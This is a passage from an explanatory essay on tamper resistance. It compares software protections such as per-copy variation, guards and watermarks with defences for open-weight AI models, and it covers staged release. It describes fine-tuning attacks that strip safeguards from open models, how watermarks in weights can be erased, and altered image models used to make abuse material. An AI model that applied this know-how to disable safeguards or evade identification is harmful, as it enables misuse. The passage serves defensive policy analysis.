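Software makers can give each customer a different version of the same protection. *Tamper Resistant Software* (Aucsmith, 1996) describes a way to do this during installation. The design uses small blocks of checking code that decrypt themselves piece by piece as they run. The installer replaces some of their instructions with randomly chosen equivalents, rearranges the code, adds random padding and encrypts the result with new random keys. Someone who has analysed a block in one copy can't predict what it looks like in another.

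This variation works well against a virus, which has to alter programs on machines that its author has never seen. But Aucsmith writes that defences can't stop attackers who own the machine "in an absolute sense", and can only make the attack a poor return on their investment. Variation makes more work for an owner who wants to publish a small patch for everyone else to apply, but not for one who publishes a whole cracked copy, because everyone who downloads it gets the same version that the owner cracked.

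Variation can also help an attacker who compares two copies byte by byte, since the bytes that differ may belong to guards. One version of the patent's scheme avoids this. Each copy contains its own watermark, a hidden number that identifies the copy, and a guard that checks the watermark. The guard is in the same place in every copy, and the other guards that protect it are also identical across copies. The copies then differ mainly in the watermark and its encrypted reference value, so comparing them reveals the watermark but not the guard. However, the same patch can then remove the guard from every copy.

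Horne and colleagues' corrector slots would make such marking easy. In the four-byte example, a corrector of 202 brought the sum to 256. If the vendor adds a watermark byte of 17 to one customer's copy, the corrector becomes 185 and the guard doesn't change.

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model normally gets the same file, so a fine-tuning recipe (a dataset, a learning rate and a number of steps) that works on one download should work on all of them, apart from some randomness in training. Developers could release variants, because many settings of the weights give the same answers. A recipe tuned to one variant might then fail on another, but fine-tuning can start from any variant, so an attacker could probably retune the recipe with a few more runs.

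Most people won't need the attack method, because they can download the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Altered versions of open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These are mostly models without special defences, so we can't infer from them how often anyone would bother to break one like SEAM. But they do show that demand exists and that altered models spread once somebody has made them.

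Hosting sites can take such models down but struggle to identify them reliably. Researchers can test with fairly little compute whether two models were trained independently, but mapping the ancestry of every model on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of these comparisons with current methods. A watermark in the weights could identify a model, or even a single copy of it, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, pruning, merging with another model or rounding the weights can make existing watermarks undetectable.

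### Repair after release

When a program's guards fail, the vendor can move and change them and ship a new version. The cracked version still runs, but users often want the new one for its features or security fixes, and if the program depends on the vendor's servers, the vendor can make the old version stop working until the user updates. The attacker then has to start again on the new version.

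The developer of an open-weight model can also release a better-defended successor, but an attacker has little reason to switch if the old model already does what they want and doesn't need a server. A developer who stops distributing the old model can make it much harder to get, as Casper and colleagues note, but can't recall existing copies. The successor may not help much even with new users because, as Henderson and colleagues observe, controls on one model achieve little if an equally capable one is freely available elsewhere.

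Developers therefore have to find the weaknesses before they release the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, for example by first letting a small group use it or offering a service that fine-tunes it on users' data. The developer can then watch what people try to do with the model and still change the safeguards. For this purpose, the service should not restrict users' data, so that attackers have no reason to disguise what they are doing.

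At other intermediate stages, the developer keeps part of the model on its own servers, ties the model to particular hardware, or encrypts it in a way that still allows computation. None of these methods is ready for routine use with large models. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part of a split model, and the encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 2 7B.

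Once a stage of a release gives outsiders the complete weights, it may be the last stage, because the weights can leak. Meta gave its original Llama model only to people who applied and accepted its terms, but the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent and Hugging Face.

Casper and colleagues also read the documentation for the most downloaded language model that each of ten organisations released in 2025. None of the developers reported staged release or training against tampering, although they may have done more than they wrote down. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model.
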